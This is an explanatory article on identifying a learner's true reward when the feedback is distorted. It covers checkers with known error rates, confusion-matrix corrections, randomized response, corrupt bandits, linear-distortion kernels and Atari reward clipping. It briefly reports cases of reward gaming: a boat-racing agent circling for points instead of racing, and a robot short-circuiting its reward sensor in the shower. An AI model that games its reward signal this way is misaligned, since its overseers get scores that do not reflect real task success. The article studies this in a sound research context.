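# Identifiability of the true objective under a known feedback distortion

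## What does it mean to recover an objective from a distorted signal?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine with numerical feedback. The learner tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scores well. Its designers want it to maximise some quantity, the *true reward*, but the learner rarely receives that quantity. It receives an *observed signal* instead, such as a sensor reading, a grader's verdict or a person's choice between two options. The *distortion* is the mapping, deterministic or random, from the true reward to the observed signal. *Identifiability* concerns whether a learner that knows the distortion can invert it to recover the true reward.

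The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined that word in 1949 (Basse and Bojinov, *A general theory of identification*, 2020), but the problem was noticed earlier. Lewbel's *The Identification Zoo* (2018) traces it to Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. The price and quantity records were accurate, but they did not determine the demand curve.

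### A checker with known error rates

Many developers train language models on mathematics and code with a *checker*, a program that compares each answer with a key or runs it against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Checkers make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects measurements from 58 studies. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model used as a judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

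Take these figures as error rates. Write *a* for the false-positive rate, the probability that a bad answer passes, and *b* for the false-negative rate, the probability that a good answer fails. Let the true reward r\* be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. If errors depend on nothing but r\*, the average verdict is

E[verdict | r\*] = a + (1 − a − b) r\*.

Setting r\* to 0 gives a, and setting it to 1 gives 1 − b, as expected. The factor J = 1 − a − b is the *signal strength*, also called Youden's index. The judge passes 83.8% of good answers and 33.6% of bad ones, so its signal strength is 0.502.

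A learner that knows a and b can't tell from a single verdict whether a given answer is good, but it can by asking the judge repeatedly if the judge's errors are independent each time. The average verdict then approaches 0.838 for a good answer and 0.336 for a bad one. But many errors depend on a property of the answer, and repetition doesn't remove them. Gupta and Joshi call these errors systematic. For example, a string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2" will reject it every time. With such errors, the two rates describe a batch of answers rather than any one of them, so the learner can work out how many answers are good but not which ones. If 60% of a batch passes the judge, and the rates hold for that batch, the share p of good answers solves 0.6 = 0.336 + 0.502p, which gives about 53%.

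A learner can recover the objective even when J is negative. If a checker is known to be wrong every time (a = b = 1, so J = −1), its verdicts are as informative as a perfect checker's, because the learner can flip each one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that training lowers accuracy when J is negative, but the learner in that paper treats the verdicts as correct.

### Rewards, policies and regret

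Most of the theory concerns learners that act over many steps. A *state* is a situation the learner can be in, an *action* is something it can do there, and a *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The learner's objective is a large total reward, usually with each later step discounted by a further factor γ below 1. R\* denotes the true reward function. A language model answering questions is a much simpler case with only one step, where the state is the question and the action is the whole answer.

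*Regret* is the expected true reward of the best policy, chosen by someone who knows the environment and R\*, minus the expected true reward of the learner's policy. The calculation does not use the observed signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat-racing game in which the trained agent earned a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but had high regret because it lost every race.

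### The distortion as a function

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) models any source of feedback as a function f from reward functions to data. If the true reward is R\*, the learner observes f(R\*).

For a deterministic distortion f is simply a rule, such as "double every reward" or "report anything above 10 as 10". A random distortion looks like a poor fit for a function, since the same reward can produce different signals on different days. The way round this is to let f return the whole probability distribution of the signal instead of a single draw from it. For the checker, f looks up each answer's true quality in a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability of each signal at each true level:

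| True quality | Verdict 0 | Verdict 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | 1 − a (judge: 0.664) | a (judge: 0.336) |
| Good answer | b (judge: 0.162) | 1 − b (judge: 0.838) |

Interpreting human feedback often requires a model of how people choose. In the Boltzmann model, a common one, a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliably the person favours the better option. Here f maps a reward function to choice probabilities, and the distortion includes the person's mistakes.

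Since all three have the same form, one definition covers them. The true reward is *identifiable* if f(R1) = f(R2) implies R1 = R2, meaning that no two different reward functions produce the same data. Mathematicians call such an f injective, or one-to-one. If f is not injective, the learner faces an *ambiguity set*, which contains every reward function R with f(R) = f(R\*). Lewbel calls this the identified set, and economists call its members observationally equivalent. Every reward function belongs to exactly one such set, and a learner with unlimited data can find out which set contains R\* but nothing about which member it is.

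Identifiability can also hold for some observations and fail for others, and Basse and Bojinov's definition includes this distinction. Under the rule that caps rewards at 10, the true reward must be 7 where the reading is 7, but it could be anything from 10 upwards where the reading is 10.

### What more data can and cannot do

Koopmans distinguished the ignorance that comes from having a finite sample from the ignorance that remains "even from an infinite number of observations". Only the second is a failure of identification. Lewbel points out that no estimator can converge on a quantity that is not identified, so identification comes logically before any question of method.

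Suppose the checker errs independently on each verdict and the learner may ask about one answer repeatedly. With the judge's J of about 0.5, the two possible averages lie half a unit apart, and 25 verdicts estimate the average to within a standard error of at most 0.1. That is usually enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. With J = 0.01, the averages lie a hundredth apart, and the learner needs about 62,500 verdicts for the same confidence. The answer's quality is identifiable in both cases, because the definition doesn't limit the number of verdicts needed, even when that number is impractically large.

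If a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, then J = 0, and good and bad answers both pass 40% of the time. A million verdicts would give an excellent estimate of that pass rate, which the learner already knew, but no number of verdicts would help the learner tell good answers from bad ones.

### The set of possible rewards

Whether f is one-to-one depends on what one feeds into it. Squaring is the simplest case: 2 and −2 have the same square, so a square determines its root only if negative roots are out of the question. (Basse and Bojinov use this example too, but they restrict the outputs to non-negative numbers, which leaves 2 and −2 both in play. The restriction has to fall on the inputs.)

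Rewards behave in the same way. Let a person choose among three answers under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and compare two reward functions:

- R1 values the answers at 0, 0 and 1.
- R2 values them at 5, 5 and 6.

R1 and R2 both give choice probabilities of about 21%, 21% and 58%, because a constant added to every option's reward cancels out of the formula. If the rewards can be any three numbers, the true reward is not identifiable. But suppose the learner knows in advance that exactly one answer has a nonzero reward, which may be positive or negative. This rules out R2 and every other shifted copy of R1, so the same choice data now determine the reward uniquely.

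Whether a distortion is reversible can depend on the set of rewards it acts on, even when the person and the data stay the same, so it is misleading to call a distortion reversible or irreversible without naming that set. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in their dictionary entry *identification*, apply the word to a model, meaning a whole set of candidates. A model is identifiable if no two of its candidates are observationally equivalent.

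Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that narrowing the set of possible rewards can never increase ambiguity and may reduce it. Their examples include reward functions that give reward for only one kind of step, much like the example above, where only one answer has value. They also note that if the set has only one member, every distortion is trivially reversible because there is nothing to learn. The true reward must lie in the narrower set, however. If all three answers in the example had some value, the learner would still arrive at a unique reward function, but it would be wrong.

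### How much the learner knows about the distortion

So far we have assumed that the learner knows f exactly, including its parameters. This is a *known distortion*, the most favourable case. Knowing f lets the learner compute a corrected reward, when one exists, whose expected value equals the true reward.

A learner may instead know only that the distortion belongs to some class. The ambiguity set then contains every reward function that could produce the signal when combined with some distortion in that class. In the earlier batch, 60% of answers passed. If the judge graded them, about 53% of the answers are good. If the rule-based checker did, with a = 0 and b = 0.104, the figure is 67%. A learner that knows only that one of the two graded the batch cannot determine which figure is correct, although it could if it knew which one.

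In the extreme case where the learner knows nothing about the distortion f, any reward function fits the signal for some choice of f. Everitt and colleagues formalize this observation as a no-free-lunch theorem.

A learner can also be sure of its f and wrong. In Skalse and Abate's description, the data come from a function g, but the learner assumes f and settles on a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R\*). If the judge graded the batch but the learner applies the rule-based checker's rates, it will estimate 67%, and grading more answers will only make it more confident in that estimate.

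Anyone who relies on published error rates faces this danger. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all of these rates come from fixed collections of answers, whereas a model's answers keep changing during training. In one study they cite, the share of wrong answers that a checker correctly rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers grew stronger, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Error rates measured on an earlier version of a model therefore give, at best, partial knowledge of the current distortion.

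### The robot in the shower

Perfect knowledge of the distortion does not guarantee recovery either. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. They describe such cases with a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*: the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a corruption function C. A dot marks true quantities and a hat marks observed ones, and the reward depends on the state s alone, so that

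R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In the kitchen the sensor works, and C_kitchen leaves every reward as it is. In the shower, C_shower sends every true reward to 1.

In the original example, the robot does not know C. Suppose instead that its designers tell it C, that rewards can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and that the sensor reads 0.5 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The robot can conclude that the kitchen's true reward is 0.5, but it can conclude nothing about the shower's, because the sensor would read 1 there whatever the true reward was. The ambiguity set therefore contains three reward functions, one for each possible value of the shower. If the shower sensor instead reported 1 − ṙ in place of ṙ, a reading of 1 would mean a true reward of 0, and knowing C would be enough to recover it. The checker with J = 0 is as uninformative as the original shower sensor, but its verdicts are random rather than constant.

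Knowing C still helps the robot, which would otherwise trust the reading and move into the shower permanently. It can now disregard the reading, but it still has to decide where to stand. It loses 0.5 of true reward at every step if it stays in the kitchen and the shower is truly worth 1, or if it moves to the shower and the shower is worth 0. Spending more time in the shower won't reveal which value is correct, but a reading of the shower taken from another room could. Such a reading is an example of what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback.

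## When can a known distortion be undone exactly?

A known deterministic distortion of reward can be undone exactly if it is one-to-one, just as a Fahrenheit reading can be converted to Celsius. If the observed signal is g(r\*), the learner applies the inverse of g to each reading and gets the true reward for that step, without averaging. Doubling the reward, adding a constant to it and reporting 1 − r\* are all one-to-one. So is a code that displays 0, 0.5 and 1 as 1, 0 and 0.5. A learner that knows this code can recover the true rewards, although one that took the displayed values at face value would pursue outcomes whose true reward is 0.

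A random distortion can rarely be undone exactly. A single signal identifies the true reward only if no other reward level could have produced it, as when a grader gives every bad answer a 0 or a 1 and every good answer a 2 or a 3. If two levels can produce the same signal, a learner who sees one signal per answer can usually recover at most an average.

### Correcting a pass-or-fail verdict

Take a checker with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so that J = 0.6. Its verdicts average 0.3 on bad answers and 0.9 on good ones, where the true rewards are 0 and 1. The learner can't change the verdicts, but it can choose what number to record for each. Let x₁ be the number it records for a pass and x₀ the number for a fail. It wants these numbers to average 0 on bad answers and 1 on good ones:

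a x₁ + (1 − a) x₀ = 0

(1 − b) x₁ + b x₀ = 1

Subtracting the upper equation from the lower gives (1 − a − b)(x₁ − x₀) = 1, so the two numbers must lie 1/J apart. Putting that back into the upper equation gives x₀ = −a/J and x₁ = (1 − a)/J, or in one line

corrected reward = (signal − a) / J.

For this checker, the corrected reward is 0.7/0.6 = 1.167 for a pass and −0.3/0.6 = −0.5 for a fail. A good answer passes 90% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.9 × 1.167 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A bad answer passes 30% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.3 × 1.167 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

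Neither number is a possible true reward, and spreading the rewards out like this costs data when J is small.

The derivation does not require J to be positive. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, then J = −0.6, so a pass becomes 0.3/(−0.6) = −0.5 and a fail becomes −0.7/(−0.6) = 1.167. These are the previous checker's two values swapped, because this checker flips every verdict. A learner that knows the error rates therefore does equally well with J = −0.6 and J = 0.6.

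At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, and the two equations have no solution. In this case b = 1 − a, so the left side of the lower equation becomes a x₁ + (1 − a) x₀, the same as the left side of the upper one. That quantity would have to equal both 0 and 1.

All this assumes that every good answer has the same chance of failing and every bad answer the same chance of passing. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives each item x its own error rates, a(x) and b(x). The same formula then applies to each item, so the probability that x is truly positive is the observed probability minus a(x), all divided by 1 − a(x) − b(x). If the two rates sum to 1, the observed probability is a(x) whatever the true probability is.

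This matters for the string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". When an answer is a decimal and the key is a fraction, that checker fails every answer, good or bad. For these answers a = 0 and b = 1, so J = 0, and even a learner that knows the fault exactly cannot correct for it. Suppose such decimals make up a tenth of the good answers, and the checker makes no other mistakes. Over the whole batch a = 0 and b = 0.1, so J = 0.9. Correcting with those batch rates turns a pass into 1.11 and leaves a fail at 0. The corrected rewards of good answers average 1, but every good fraction gets 1.11 and every good decimal gets 0, so the learner has a reason to stop writing decimals even though the true reward doesn't favor fractions.

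### From surveys to reinforcement learning

The formula comes from survey research. People who don't want to admit something to an interviewer may lie or refuse to answer. Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed distorting the answers on purpose. Everyone belongs to group A or group B, and the interviewer wants to know the share in A. Each interviewee spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. It points to "A" with probability p and to "B" otherwise, and the interviewee reports only whether it points to their own group.

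A member of A says yes with probability p, and a member of B with probability 1 − p. In the terms used here a and b both equal 1 − p, and J is 2p − 1. Warner's estimate of the share in A is

(share of yes answers − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1),

which is the corrected reward averaged over the people interviewed. If p = 0.75 and 40% say yes, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50, or 30%. Warner notes that p = 1/2 yields no information at all, and adds in a footnote that with two groups, telling the truth 0.2 of the time is equivalent to telling it 0.8 of the time. That is the point about negative J.

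Randomised response is a very clear case of a known distortion, since the error rates are printed on the interviewer's spinner. The interviewer can learn the share of people in group A without learning which group any individual belongs to, so people have less reason to lie. This protection lasts only while each person spins once. Someone who answered a hundred times, with a fresh spin each time, would reveal their group.

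Rogan and Gladen (1978) applied the same arithmetic to imperfect tests, and recent work uses it to grade language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the calculation that put the share of good answers in the earlier batch at about 53%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that the estimate is unbiased when the judge's error rates are known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable as J gets small.

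Estimating a share is easier than learning from individual examples. A program that learns to sort examples into positive and negative usually does so by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits each label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, asked what to do when some of the labels are wrong and the two error rates are known. Their answer was to leave the labels alone and replace the loss. Suppose a prediction has a loss of 0.2 if the label is positive and 1.6 if it is negative, and let the labels have the error rates of the checker above, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The corrected losses are

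- (0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.6)/0.6 = −0.033 for an observed positive label
- (0.9 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.2)/0.6 = 2.3 for an observed negative label.

For a truly positive example the average is 0.9 × (−0.033) + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.2, and for a truly negative one it is 0.3 × (−0.033) + 0.7 × 2.3 = 1.6. These are the losses that clean labels would have given, and the correction works without identifying which labels were wrong. Natarajan and colleagues assume that the error rates sum to less than 1, which rules out negative J, but their algebra also works when J is negative.

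Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied the idea to learners that act. Their *surrogate reward* for the two-level case is the corrected reward derived above, stated for any two reward values instead of 0 and 1. They used it in Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, for each state and action, of the total discounted reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. They proved that with finitely many states and actions, and step sizes that shrink at the usual rate, these estimates converge with probability 1 to the values the learner would have reached on true rewards. The corrected rewards are noisier, but the noise cancels on average and Q-learning averages over many steps, so the noise doesn't change the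 values it converges to.

This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues. That theorem assumes nothing about the corruption, while Wang and colleagues assume that a single table of error probabilities applies in every state. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies the same correction to language model training.

### More than two levels

With more levels, the learner needs the whole confusion matrix C, whose rows correspond to true levels. Let R be the list of true reward values and x the list of numbers the learner records, one for each signal. The average recorded number at each true level is Cx, so the learner chooses x so that Cx = R. If C is invertible, the solution is x = C⁻¹R, which is Wang and colleagues' general formula.

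Suppose the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and a grader reports the correct level 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Solving the three equations gives −0.214, 0.5 and 1.214 as the numbers to record in place of reported levels 0, 0.5 and 1. An answer worth 0 then averages 0.8 × (−0.214) + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.214 = 0, and the other two levels can be checked the same way.

van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, state the condition behind all these cases. A distortion T turns a distribution over true levels into a distribution over signals. They call T *reconstructible* if it has a linear left inverse, meaning a linear map that returns the original distribution when applied after T. For a confusion matrix, this requires that no row be a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. Two rows that each sum to 1 can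 fail the test only by being identical, which happens when a = 1 − b, so for a pass-or-fail verdict the condition reduces to J ≠ 0. For the three-level grader, an earlier version of the work, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, puts the only failure at an error rate of two thirds, where every true level produces all three signals equally often.

Van Rooyen and Williamson show that the left inverse can have negative entries, so it need not be a random process itself. For a binary label that flips 20% of the time, an observed "good" counts as 4/3 of a good answer and -1/3 of a bad one. These weights can correct totals over many answers, but they can't be used to repair a single label, because no process can output a label with negative probability.

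A known distortion can still be undone exactly when there are more signals than levels. Suppose a checker times out on 20% of answers, good or bad, and is otherwise always right. This resembles semi-supervised learning, where some examples have no label. The learner could record 1.25 for a pass and 0 for everything else, or 1.125 for a pass, 0.5 for a timeout and −0.125 for a fail. Both choices average 1 on good answers and 0 on bad ones, so the corrected reward is not unique, and the learner can pick the version with the least noise. The distortion can also be reversible when a grader gives a shortlist of possible labels. In van Rooyen and Williamson's example, the shortlist always contains the correct label and includes each wrong one with probability σ. The distortion is reversible unless σ = 1, when every shortlist contains every label.

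Distortions often come in chains, as when a checker reads an answer and faulty software then logs the checker's verdict. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that a chain of reconstructible distortions is also reconstructible. The learner undoes the last distortion first and works backwards. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the signal strengths multiply, so a checker with J = 0.6 and a log that flips 10% of entries (J = 0.8) together have J = 0.48. If any link has J = 0, the whole chain has J = 0.

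A finite table of probabilities can't cover continuous rewards, so Wang and colleagues divide the reward range into intervals and treat each as a level. They used 17 intervals in one experiment on keeping a pendulum upright. Different rewards in the same interval are rounded to the same value, so the correction recovers the rounded reward, not the original. Finer intervals reduce the rounding error but enlarge the table the learner must know.

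The known matrix can also be used without inverting it. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call the method described so far the *backward* correction. Their *forward* correction distorts the prediction instead of changing the labels or the form of the loss. The network predicts the true label, the matrix converts that into a prediction of the noisy label, and training compares this with the observed label. For a suitable loss, and a network flexible enough to fit the truth, both methods have the same best solution. The forward method has a weaker guarantee because it preserves only the best solution, not the loss of every candidate, but it did better in their experiments on images and text.

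### Recovering the distribution, the mean or a fixed value

A left inverse cannot exist when there are fewer signals than levels, because the rows of such a table are never independent. How much the learner can still recover, if anything, depends on the numbers in that table. Suppose an answer can be worthless (0), half right (0.5) or fully right (1), and a grader reports only 0 or 1. The table compares a *steady* grader with a *harsh* one, which is tougher on half-right answers.

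| True reward | Steady: signal 0 | Steady: signal 1 | Harsh: signal 0 | Harsh: signal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose a policy writes many answers and the steady grader marks each one once. The grader gives a 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8 r\*, where r\* is the true reward. The average signal is therefore 0.1 plus 0.8 times the average reward, whatever mixture of answers the policy writes. If 58% of the signals are 1s, the mean reward is 0.6. To correct for the distortion, the learner can record (signal − 0.1)/0.8, which is 1.125 for a 1 and −0.125 for a 0.

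The share of 1s doesn't determine the distribution of rewards. A policy whose answers are all half right receives 1s half the time, and so does a policy whose answers are worthless half the time and fully right the other half. A distribution over three reward levels has two free parameters, and the share of 1s gives only one equation for them. A learner that maximises expected reward doesn't need to distinguish the two policies, since both have an expected reward of 0.5, but a designer who particularly wanted to avoid worthless answers would.

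With the harsh grader, the mean reward can't be recovered either. The policy that is always half right gets 30% ones. So does a policy that writes worthless answers three quarters of the time and fully right ones the rest, since 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. Yet their mean rewards are 0.5 and 0.25. There is also no corrected reward, because the top and bottom rows again require the learner to record −0.125 and 1.125, which average 0.25 on half-right answers instead of 0.5.

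We can still use the harsh grader to find the value of a single answer. If it marks the same answer repeatedly, with independent errors, the share of 1s approaches 10%, 30% or 90%, and each of these corresponds to only one level. This works because a single answer has a fixed reward. The policy's mean reward couldn't be recovered because its rewards varied from answer to answer, and a mixture of low and high rewards can produce the same share of 1s as a middling reward.

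Each kind of recovery has its own condition on the table:

- The distribution is recoverable if no row is a weighted sum of the others.
- The mean is recoverable if the list of true rewards is a weighted sum of the columns, because the weights are then the numbers to record.
- A fixed value is recoverable if no two rows are identical.

A distortion that satisfies one condition also satisfies those below it. The conditions assume that any mixture of levels is possible. If the learner knew that the policy never wrote half-right answers, it could ignore the middle row. The harsh grader would then become an ordinary checker with a = b = 0.1, and the learner could recover even the distribution.

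A learner's ability to work out the table C for itself also depends on whether the reward varies. Wang and colleagues give a method for estimating C, but only for rewards that are fixed for each state and action. If the reward varies at random, they explain, a clean signal of it can look exactly like a noisy signal of a steadier reward.

The condition for the mean has a more general form in *partial monitoring*, a theory of repeated decisions in which the learner sees a symbol instead of its loss. For example, a factory can ship a batch untested and lose 1 if it is bad, or open the batch, which always loses 0.3 and reveals its quality. Shipping produces no feedback, but the factory can still estimate the average difference in loss between the two actions by opening some batches, because the loss from shipping minus the loss from opening is 0.7 for a bad batch and −0.3 for a good one. Under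 the definition in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026), a game is *globally observable* if, for every pair of actions, the difference in loss can be written as a sum of functions of the symbols that all the actions would produce. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2015) gives the equivalent condition in linear algebra, which is that each difference must lie in the space spanned by the rows of the actions' signal tables.

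Unlike the condition for the mean, global observability allows the feedback to come from an action other than the ones being compared, and the learner needs only the differences in loss between actions, not the loss of each. If global observability fails, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits that result to Piccolboni and Schindelhauer.

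### When each option has its own distortion

When one grader marks every option with the same error rates and has a positive J, the option with the higher pass rate is also the better one, so a learner that only has to pick the best option could skip the correction. This no longer holds when the error rates differ between options.

Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017) study this case in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*. In a *bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each choice yields a random reward. In their *corrupt bandit*, the learner sees feedback instead of the reward. The average feedback for an arm is λ = g(μ), where μ is the arm's average reward and g is a known function that may differ from arm to arm. One of their examples is online advertising, where a click reliably means that the user liked the advertisement, but a missing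 click may mean dislike or a lost network packet, so a = 0 and b > 0. Another is a recommender system whose users apply Warner's method to their own ratings before sending them.

For yes-or-no rewards with fixed error rates, g is the straight line from earlier, g(μ) = a + Jμ. Suppose a model can answer questions in two ways:

- Option A is to explain the answer in prose. It succeeds 50% of the time, and a lenient judge passes every good explanation and 40% of bad ones (a = 0.4, b = 0).
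- Option B is to write a program. It succeeds 60% of the time, and a strict test suite passes no bad program but fails 10% of good ones (a = 0, b = 0.1).

A scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, while B scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A learner that maximizes these scores will settle on A and lose 0.1 of true reward at every step, and more data will not correct the mistake. Correcting each score with its own rates gives (0.70 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5 for A and 0.54/0.9 = 0.6 for B, which correctly ranks B above A.

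Gajane and colleagues simulated a reversal of this kind. The best of ten arms had an average reward of 0.9 but gave truthful feedback only 60% of the time, so its feedback averaged 0.58. The other nine had an average reward of 0.8 and gave truthful feedback 90% of the time, so their feedback averaged 0.74. Standard bandit algorithms that treated feedback as reward failed to find the best arm.

Their main algorithm resembles the forward correction. For each arm, it passes candidate average rewards through g and checks whether the results are compatible with the feedback so far. It then chooses the arm with the highest compatible candidate. They compared it with a simpler method that applies the inverse of g to each signal and runs a standard algorithm on the results. The simpler method is unbiased for straight-line distortions, but it did worse because it ignores the extra noise that inversion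 creates.

Correcting each signal separately can fail when the distortion is curved. Suppose the feedback on a film is 1 only if two randomly chosen viewers both like it, so that g(μ) = μ². A film that 60% of viewers like gets feedback averaging 0.36, and the square root of that average is 0.6. But taking the square root of each signal before averaging still gives 0.36, because every signal is 0 or 1 and the square root leaves both unchanged. Replacing 0 and 1 with any other pair of numbers also fails, because the average is then a straight-line function of μ², and no such function equals μ for every film. No corrected reward exists here, but the average reward is still identifiable because the learner can average the signals first and then invert the distortion.

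A curve causes worse trouble than this if it changes direction instead of always rising or always falling. Suppose the feedback on film C records whether two randomly chosen viewers disagree about it. The chance of that is 2μ(1 − μ), which is highest when the audience is evenly split and low when nearly everyone agrees. If C's disagreement rate is 42%, then either 30% or 70% of viewers like it. Film D's ratings are undistorted, and 60% of viewers like it. D is therefore better if C's figure is 30%, and C is better if it is 70%, but the feedback is identical in both cases, however long the learner keeps showing both films. A learner that favours C loses 0.3 per showing in the first case, and one that favours D loses 0.1 per showing in the second.

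Gajane and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret that captures part of this problem. For each inferior arm, the bound compares the feedback the arm actually gives with the feedback it would give if its average reward matched the best arm's. The closer these are, the more often any good algorithm must try the arm, and if they coincide the bound becomes infinite. They therefore require g to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in their algorithms, but conjecture that their main algorithm could work without this requirement as long as the two kinds of feedback never coincide. The films are a counterexample. If 30% of viewers like C, its disagreement rate is 42%, whereas it would be 48% if C were as popular as D. These rates differ, as the conjecture requires, but C would also have a 42% disagreement rate if 70% of viewers liked it. The algorithm always assumes the highest average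 reward compatible with the feedback, so it would rank C above D and keep showing it.

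## What is lost when different objectives produce the same signal?

Film C's disagreement rate of 42% fits two levels of popularity, 30% and 70%. Many distortions leave far more possibilities. The table lists five common kinds, each with an example reading and the true rewards that would produce it.

| Distortion | Example reading | True rewards that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to the range −1 to 1 | 1 | Anything from 1 upwards |
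| Rounding to the nearest whole grade | 3 | Anything from 2.5 to 3.5 |
| A pass mark of 0.6, for rewards between 0 and 1 | Pass | Anything from 0.6 to 1 |
| A sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | Anything at all |
| One total for a two-step episode | 5 | Any two rewards that add up to 5 |

When each option has a fixed reward, the first three distortions can mislead the learner only between options with equal readings, because an option with a higher reading is always truly better. With whole grades, choosing the worse of two such options loses at most 1 in reward. With the pass mark, it loses at most 0.4 between two passes and 0.6 between two fails. With clipping, the loss has no limit, since a reading of 1 could come from a reward of 1 or of a million. The stuck sensor gives every option the same reading, so it doesn't help the learner choose.

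If an option's reward varies, clipping can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second option's average reward is 5, but clipping rewards at 1 reduces it to 0.5, below the first option's average of 1. A learner that accounts for the clipping won't rank the options by these clipped averages, but it can infer only that the first option's true average is at least 1 and the second's is at least 0.5.

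An episode total links the possible values of different steps. If a two-step episode totals 5 and the first step was worth 2, the second must have been worth 3. With the other four distortions, the possible values for one step don't depend on those for another, so the ambiguity set contains every combination of them.

### The kernel of a linear distortion

Totals are an example of a *linear* distortion, in which each observed number is a weighted sum of true rewards. Suppose a robot cleans the hall and the kitchen on its morning shift, and the kitchen and the bathroom on its evening shift. Its owner gives one score per shift, which is the sum of the rewards for the two rooms. The weights form a matrix M:

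| | Hall | Kitchen | Bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning total | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evening total | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let the true rewards be r\* = (2, 3, 1), in the order of the columns. The robot sees M r\*, which is a morning total of 5 and an evening total of 4. Another list of rewards r gives the same totals exactly when M r = M r\*, or

M (r − r\*) = 0.

The lists that M turns into zeros make up its *kernel*. The ambiguity set of a linear distortion is therefore the true reward plus anything in the kernel. Here, any change to the kitchen's reward needs an opposite change in the hall to keep the morning total fixed, and an opposite change in the bathroom to keep the evening total fixed. The kernel therefore consists of all multiples of (1, −1, 1), and the ambiguity set is

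(2 + t, 3 − t, 1 + t) for any number t.

At t = 0 the kitchen is the most valuable room, but at t = 1 the rewards are (3, 2, 2) and the hall is the most valuable. Scoring more shifts would give the robot no information about t. The robot can still choose correctly between the two shifts, because every member of the set gives the same totals for them, but if the owner asks it to clean only the most valuable room, it can't tell which room that is.

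If the kernel contains only the zero vector, M has a left inverse and there is no ambiguity. The steady grader from the previous section doesn't meet this condition when the learner is trying to recover the whole distribution of rewards. The two policies that earned the same share of 1s from it differ in how often they reach each reward level, and the difference, (0.5, −1, 0.5), is in the kernel.

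### Reward clipping in Atari games

Designers sometimes choose a many-to-one distortion on purpose. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents on seven video games with the same learning algorithm and settings. The true reward was the change in the game's score, and scores differ enormously between games. The highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Since no single learning rate suits such a range, the 2013 paper replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. It acknowledged that this might hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

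Later agents clipped rewards to the range −1 to 1, which has the same effect on whole-number scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes clipped rewards as partially observable, because a reward of 1,000 looks the same to the agent as a reward of 1.

Clipping can change which policies are best. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) considers a version of Bowling with a single throw. After clipping, any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. In the full game, Rainbow, a leading agent of the time that learned from clipped rewards, scored 30.0, while random play scored 35.2. The paper's own agent, trained on unclipped rewards, scored 216.3. That gap overstates the harm from clipping because the paper's agent also learned from human demonstrations and planned further ahead.

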